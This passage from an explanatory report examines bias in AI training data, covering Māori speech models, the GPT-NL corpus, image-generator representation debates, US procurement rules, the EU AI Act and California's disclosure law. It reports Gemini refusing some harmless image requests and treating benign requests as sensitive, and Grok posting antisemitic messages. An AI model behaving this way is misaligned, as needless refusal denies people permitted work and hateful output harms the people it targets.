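A later version had a lower average error rate than its predecessor but could no longer handle the northern pronunciation reliably. It wrote *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which is gibberish. A developer who looked only at the average error rate would have released the model, but Te Hiku's language specialists held it back because it failed the community it was meant to serve.

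The team suspected that 930 hours of newly added English had taught the model to write every "h" sound as "h". They added about 90 hours of recordings with many regional voices and more than 500 hours of synthetic examples that switch between languages. The specialists then approved the model, and its error rate had fallen further. Leoni and colleagues did not test the two additions separately, so the 90 hours may not explain all of the improvement. But people who knew the dialect noticed the fault and knew which recordings might fix it.

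Volunteers supplied the voice recordings, but the technology still needed public money. Scoop reported in 2019 that the New Zealand government had awarded $13 million to Papa Reo, Te Hiku's platform for language technology. The platform is also meant to help other small Indigenous communities build their own tools, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*.

### What permission leaves out

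GPT-NL, a language model funded by the Dutch government, shows how asking for permission can also skew the data. Its developers wanted only text that was in the public domain, published under a licence that allows commercial use, or used with its owners' agreement. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes the 36 billion Dutch tokens they could publish on these terms.

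| Source of the Dutch text | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal council documents | 14.1 | 39% |
| Other government, parliamentary, court and EU documents | 9.8 | 27% |
| YouTube transcripts translated by machine | 6.2 | 17% |
| Archives and old books | 4.1 | 11% |
| Database facts turned into sentences | 1.3 | 4% |
| Web pages | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| Other | 0.9 | 2% |

About two-thirds of the text is official, so the corpus has far more of the language used in council meetings than of the language people use with friends. The YouTube transcripts add many more speakers, but they were speaking English or Spanish. The developers left out Wikipedia because its licence might have required them to release the model on the same terms. They also found 2.8 billion tokens of Dutch web text that seemed to have an open licence, but kept less than 2% after applying strict rules and checking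 the largest sites by hand.

Van Oort and colleagues protected some variety by working with one collection at a time. Software that identifies Dutch can give dialects a low score, so the team inspected samples and adjusted the filter for each collection. They report no comparison between a model trained on this corpus and one trained on ordinary web text, so the corpus's effect on bias is unknown. The full model also learned from about 25 billion Dutch tokens licensed from news publishers and other partners, which outsiders can't inspect.

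### Can a small collection change a large model?

A few hundred pictures have almost no influence when mixed with hundreds of millions from the web. *Modest, artistic, and radical solutions to the environmental impact* (2026), which proposes a tiny image generator based on museum textiles and Islamic calligraphy, would therefore give the donated pictures extra weight. This weighting depends on the new collection, which supplies the pictures.

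Another option is to adapt a finished model. A method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the model's existing numbers alone and trains a small add-on. Suppose one layer of a model contains a table W of 4,000 × 4,000 numbers, or 16 million. LoRA replaces it with

W + B × A

where B has 4,000 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,000 columns. Training changes only the 128,000 numbers in B and A, less than 1% of the original table. This makes it possible to teach a model a local style with few examples and little computing power.

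In *From Remembering to Shaping*, Yang, Nah and colleagues (2026) trained such an add-on with 312 images of Haipai architecture, the mixture of Chinese and Western styles found in Shanghai. Nine pairs of people then used an image generator to build a Shanghai street in virtual reality. The unmodified generator tended to produce lanterns, upturned roofs and a lot of red. One participant said the result looked like "a building from the underworld". Another pair, using the add-on, asked only for a red restaurant and got a two-storey building in an old Shanghai style that they liked.

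These reactions are encouraging, but participants knew when they were using the add-on and could ask for it when the ordinary model disappointed them, so the study was not a controlled test. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the add-on covers only one of the city's styles.

Research on Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan, is at an earlier stage. Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, warns that a tool can make a language easier to use while pushing its speakers towards one standard form. Chang sets out eight propositions for other researchers to test, including that a model will make fewer culturally serious errors if the community has real authority to evaluate and correct it. Te Hiku's rejected model fits that prediction, but it is a single case. Chang also cites an experiment in which letting a model search for information improved its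 factual answers about cultures, but did not make it seem more familiar with them and could make its answers more stereotyped. Supplying facts about a culture may therefore be a poor substitute for examples of how its members speak and write.

### Who may use the data, and who benefits?

A company could record a minority language in the name of inclusion, then sell the resulting product back to the speakers. Individual consent doesn't fully prevent this, because a tool that imitates or monitors a language affects everyone who speaks it, not only those who agreed to be recorded.

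Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that a people should govern data about itself, including its language, ancestry and land. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, summarised this approach in the CARE principles:

- **Collective benefit:** the community as a whole should gain from the data.
- **Authority to control:** the community should decide who may use them and how.
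- **Responsibility:** users should show how their work supports the community.
- **Ethics:** the community's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

They complement the older FAIR principles for scientific data, which aim to make data easy to find, access, combine and reuse. Easy reuse helps researchers, but it also helps companies that give nothing in return.

Te Hiku puts similar ideas into a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. As Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, anyone who wants to connect software to its language tools must sign a binding agreement. The agreement forbids surveillance, tracking and using the tools to build collections of Māori text or speech, so a company may not transcribe Māori broadcasts with Te Hiku's software to train a competitor. The public broadcaster RNZ also set conditions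 when it agreed to share its Māori recordings. According to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), nobody may profit from access to the recordings or reuse them in ways not agreed, and there must be a review of whether the tools handle dialects better.

Such a licence binds only those who sign it, so a developer who copies Māori speech from a public website has made no promise to Te Hiku. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. Some communities attach digital labels to their heritage in public collections. The labels have no legal force, but they show willing researchers how the community wants the material to be treated. The Passamaquoddy, a tribe in north-eastern North America, have labelled recordings from 1890 held by the Library of Congress.

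Restricting access also makes it harder for outsiders to check a collection for bias or use it to improve other models. But Te Hiku Media argues in *papareo api*, which contains the licence, that colonisation has held back Māori people's ability to innovate, and that opening everything would allow colonisation to continue in digital form. A community could partly address the concern about bias by publishing the number of speakers of each age, dialect and region in its collection without releasing the recordings.

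### Who speaks for a community?

Even a collection made with a community can treat a few members as representative of everyone. Only two of the 18 people who built the Shanghai streets collection gave the city as their hometown, though all had lived, worked or studied there for at least three years. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes an image generator for "Qatari/Arabic/Islamic" settings, trained further on pictures of local subjects that are probably rare in web collections, such as a museum in Doha. Its developers also want it to follow local norms of modesty. Those three words cover very different populations, so someone has to choose whose norms the model follows.

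The best reply is to collect variety within a community as deliberately as variety between communities. When Te Hiku wants a model to transcribe many kinds of voices, its staff choose recordings from men and women, different ages and tribes, and both native speakers and learners. This doesn't settle who should decide for the group. Taiuru, for example, argues that discussions of Māori data sovereignty have relied on European ideas of Māori society and ignored traditional forms of ownership. Taiuru proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's.

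Some communities may prefer to stay out of AI training altogether, or to keep part of their knowledge out. Te Hiku's staff hold back knowledge that only certain people are supposed to have. A gap in a corpus can therefore be deliberate, and a developer who fills it with text from the web overrides the community's decision. But a refusal by leaders also affects members who want AI to work well in their language.

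A community that withholds its data from large companies can still build tools for itself. Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice made from less than eight hours of good recordings, although the usual advice is to use hundreds. The researchers adapted existing pronunciation rules for Māori, so the model had less to learn from the recordings. They chose software that can run on a local computer without an internet connection.

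## Who decides what counts as bias, and what does the law require?

Te Hiku Media can decide which Māori recordings to collect because it belongs to the tribes whose language it records. No similar organisation represents the billions of people whose pictures and writing end up in web collections, so developers choose for them. Governments have begun to limit those choices, but they disagree about what counts as bias. Even when data accurately record an injustice, someone must still decide whether a model should reproduce it.

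### Which pictures should a model learn for "chief executive"?

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson found that women made up 11% of the people in Google's image results for "CEO". According to US labour statistics, 27% of chief executives were women. People give at least four different answers about what a developer should do with the 11% before training an image generator on similar pictures.

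Some would correct it to 27%, because they think data should mirror the world as it is. A count gives people with opposing politics a shared standard they can check. A model that showed equality where none exists could also hide the discrimination that campaigners want to expose. But someone still has to choose which part of the world to mirror. The 27% includes the heads of small organisations, whereas women ran only 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018. A worldwide count would give another figure.

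Others want the data to reflect what is just, because models influence the world they describe. When Kay and colleagues altered the search results, people's estimates of women's share of an occupation shifted slightly towards the altered results. The argument is stronger for a model that selects job applicants, since past discrimination does not entitle an employer to keep discriminating. For the pictures, this view suggests showing equal numbers of men and women. It is less clear about race, because a fair mix could match the population of the company's country, the user's country or the world.

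The choice greatly affects what one user sees. If a generator produces four pictures per request and picks each person's gender independently, the chance that all four show men is (1 − women's share)⁴.

| Target for the training pictures | Women's share | Chance that all four pictures show men |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune 500 companies in 2018 | 5% | 81% |
| Image search results in the 2015 study | 11% | 63% |
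| US chief executives in the 2015 study | 27% | 28% |
| Equal numbers | 50% | 6% |

Even a generator that mirrored the Fortune 500 perfectly would usually show no women at all.

A third group, which includes Crawford and Paglen, denies that any collection can be neutral, so developers should explain their choices and let others challenge them. A developer could publish the target and the reasons for it, and let users change the mix. This suits a disagreement that may never end, because people can accept a fair procedure without agreeing on the result. But the generator still needs a default for someone who types only "chief executive", and being open about that default doesn't settle what it should be.

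The fourth answer is to leave the 11% alone, because developers who adjust it impose their own politics. A few companies can make the same change for hundreds of millions of people, who didn't elect them and often can't see what they did. This is a strong argument against hidden corrections but a weaker one for keeping the 11%, because that figure already reflects how photographers, search engines and filter designers shaped the collection.

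The conflict is smallest when the request itself determines what is accurate. A picture of the US Founding Fathers should show white men under any of the four views, unless the user asks for something else.

### How Gemini over-corrected

Google's chatbot Gemini failed on this kind of request in February 2024, when it produced pictures of Black and Asian people as German soldiers of 1943 and of people of colour as Founding Fathers. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people while engineers worked on a fix.

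Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, gave two causes in a company blog post that month. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

The error therefore came from a correction Google added to the system, not from a shortage of white Founding Fathers in the training pictures. Raghavan didn't specify whether "tuning" meant further training, automatic changes to users' requests or both. Either could cause the error if it promoted variety regardless of the date and place in the request.

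The episode supports the case against hidden curation, but it doesn't show that developers should never correct a skew. Google was trying to avoid the opposite failure, in which a request for "a chief executive" produces almost only white men.

### The US order on "woke AI"

Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) reported that President Trump signed an executive order on 23 July 2025 after telling an AI summit that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It doesn't name Google, and it attributes the changes to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy.

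The order restricts what federal agencies may buy, not what companies may sell to the public. Agencies may buy only language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking:** the model should give truthful answers to factual questions, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the model should be nonpartisan, and developers should not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

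This combines the demand that models act as a mirror with the objection to curation. It also includes part of the case for openness, because vendors can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing their judgements, for example in the model's standing instructions.

The two principles can conflict. The order's definition of DEI covers distorting facts about race or sex, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that accurately summarises the Justice Department's findings on the New Orleans police has to mention racial disparities that crime rates alone could not explain. The order provides no test for distinguishing such a finding from an ideological concept.

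The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into purchasing rules. Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask about training, content filters and bias test results. One suggested test uses pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, an agency could request one speech for a tax cut and another against it, then check whether the two are equally well argued.

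None of these rules sets a target for who should appear in the training data. Agencies must follow them when buying language models but need only use them as a guide "where practicable" when buying image generators, even though the order's first example was altered pictures. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The wording has already proved hard to put into contracts. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed terms that repeated the ban on "ideological dogmas", according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). The version that took effect on 19 October dropped most of this language. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build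 models that prioritise accuracy, and must tell the government within seven days of a change that materially increases biased output. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects that nobody has defined "ideological content". Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, also quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who thinks the shorter clause is less open to political misuse than the drafts but that an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

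Other departments have kept the original terms. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on the two principles in May. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), a Pentagon memo of 20 October reminded buyers that compliance is mandatory and included template contract language.

### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

In June 2025, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would use its chatbot Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then train a new model on the result. He complained that models trained on uncorrected data contained too much garbage. He also asked users of X, his social network, for "divisive facts" to use in training, by which he meant claims that were politically incorrect but true.

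Correcting a wrong date in a corpus would make it reflect the world more accurately. But someone also has to decide which facts are missing and which disputed claims are errors, so the plan is curation on a much larger scale than Google's. The model doing the rewriting would have learned from the same uncorrected text, so it could miss errors it had picked up there. Rewriting could also make the corpus more uniform.

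Outsiders can't easily check how far xAI has carried out the plan, since the company met none of the criteria on training data in the 2025 transparency index. Grok's best-known failure, when it posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler in July 2025, is not evidence either way. xAI blamed an update to the software and instructions around the model, not the model itself, so as with Gemini, the company did not trace the fault to the original corpus.

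### What is in force in December 2026?

The European Union's AI Act regulates training data more directly than the US order, but its main rule on bias does not apply yet. An amending law, the digital omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It delayed the rules for high-risk systems and widened the permission to use sensitive data to find bias.

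| Rule | Whom it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10: examine data for bias | Providers of high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 4a: permission to use sensitive data against bias | Providers and users of AI systems | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 53: public summary of training content | Developers of general-purpose models | Applies to models released since August 2025; older models have until August 2027 |
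| California's AB 2013: public summary of training data | Developers of generative AI | In force since 1 January 2026, but xAI is challenging it in court |
| US Executive Order 14319 | Language models bought by federal agencies | In force through purchasing rules and contracts |

The original high-risk deadlines were August 2026 and August 2027. ComplexDiscovery gives both new dates, and the Slovenian regulator, AKOS, confirms the first in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

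### What Article 10 asks developers to examine

High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, lending, education and policing. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers of these systems to manage how they collect, label and clean data, and to state their assumptions about what the data measure. The developer of a hospital algorithm like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied would therefore have to write down that it used cost as a measure of medical need, which would make this weakness easier to notice.

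Providers must then look for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps against them. The article emphasises cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when a system directs police patrols and the patrols affect the crime records it later uses. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people and places the system is meant for, and as free of errors as possible.

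These duties draw on two of the rival views: the requirement for representative data reflects the view that data should match the world as it is, and the ban on discrimination reflects the view that data should support fair treatment. A provider can meet the first duty and fail the second if its data contain examples shaped by past discrimination. The article doesn't set a numerical target for either.

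It also wouldn't apply to most generated pictures of chief executives, because an ordinary image generator isn't a high-risk system, though a program that screens candidates for the job would be.

### When may developers use sensitive data?

Testing a model for racial bias usually requires data on people's ethnicity, and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally forbids using such data without a special justification. The restriction also covers health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex, so checking for a gender gap is legally easier than checking for a racial one. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024), a legal analysis of the AI Act's original exception to this restriction, treats the problem as a clash between data protection and anti-discrimination law.

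That exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. The omnibus replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and the organisations that use them. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) stresses that the use of sensitive data must still be "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. According to DLA Piper, the conditions are cumulative. The main ones are:

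1. No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively.
2. The developer limits re-use and protects the data, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the developer keeps a record of it.
4. Nobody outside the organisation receives the data.
5. The developer deletes the data after correcting the bias or when the permitted storage period ends, whichever comes first.
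6. Written records explain why the developer needed sensitive data.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its algorithm underestimates the needs of an ethnic minority. The hospital would have a good argument under the first condition, because invented patient records would not show how the algorithm treats its real patients. But the fifth condition makes it harder to repeat the test a year later with the same records.

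The limits of the permission are still unclear. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* argues that lawmakers were probably thinking of threats to health and safety or discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, not every possible unfairness. For instance, they probably did not mean developers to process trade union membership except in very specific employment contexts. James Davenport, who leads the group writing the European standard on data for the AI Act, explains in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that the group left out the original exception because it was a permission and not a duty, and because nobody knew how to standardise a phrase such as "strictly necessary". A cautious developer may therefore decide that it is safer not to look for bias.

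### Do public summaries help find bias?

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, must publish a summary of the content used to train them. The European Commission's template from July 2025 asks for the approximate amount of data, the main datasets, and the web domains that supplied the most text or pictures. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights. A list of domains could show that a corpus relies heavily on American news sites, but not how those sites portray people. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, was due to gain full enforcement powers in August 2026.

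California's legislators were more clearly concerned with bias. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) argues that openness about training data helps people identify and reduce bias. Opponents replied that disclosure could expose business strategies and that the law should cover only high-risk systems.

The final law is less useful for this purpose than the draft the committee examined. FindLaw's copy lists twelve topics, including the sources of the datasets, their size, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. Two changes matter for bias:

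- The draft asked developers to define each category in the data and give sample values. The final law asks only for the types of labels or, for unlabelled data, their general characteristics.
- The draft asked for a description of any cleaning or filtering. The final law asks whether there was any and what it was for.

A developer can therefore comply without revealing whose writing a filter removed. The legislature also narrowed the law from AI in general to generative AI. The California Labor Federation had supported the bill partly because employers can use AI to decide who gets a job, but the narrowed law doesn't cover a program that only scores applicants.

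xAI objected even to the shorter list and sued in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports the company's argument that information about training data is a trade secret whose value depends on keeping it from the public. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, ruling that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

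The company appealed. California replied that the summaries are factual product information that can help people work out where a system's biases come from. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a supporting brief arguing that a few large companies control what the public knows about these systems. At the hearing on 18 November, one judge asked where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November.

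The published summaries of training data are broad. OpenAI's summary groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. California's law sets no penalty of its own, but the state could probably sue under its general law against unfair competition, and its Department of Justice has requested money for enforcement.

### Disparate impact

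The most important US legal tool against tainted training data is the doctrine of disparate impact, which predates machine learning. Under this doctrine, a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages one group much more than another without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended it to. This suits models trained on prejudiced decisions, because their developers may not have intended to discriminate.

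The federal government has largely stopped using disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed the concept from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. But Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring their own cases, including against employers that use AI.

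States can act too. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had trained a model on arbitrary human decisions and had not tested its models for disparate impact. It also alleged that one model had used the loan default rate of each applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models for unfair outcomes.
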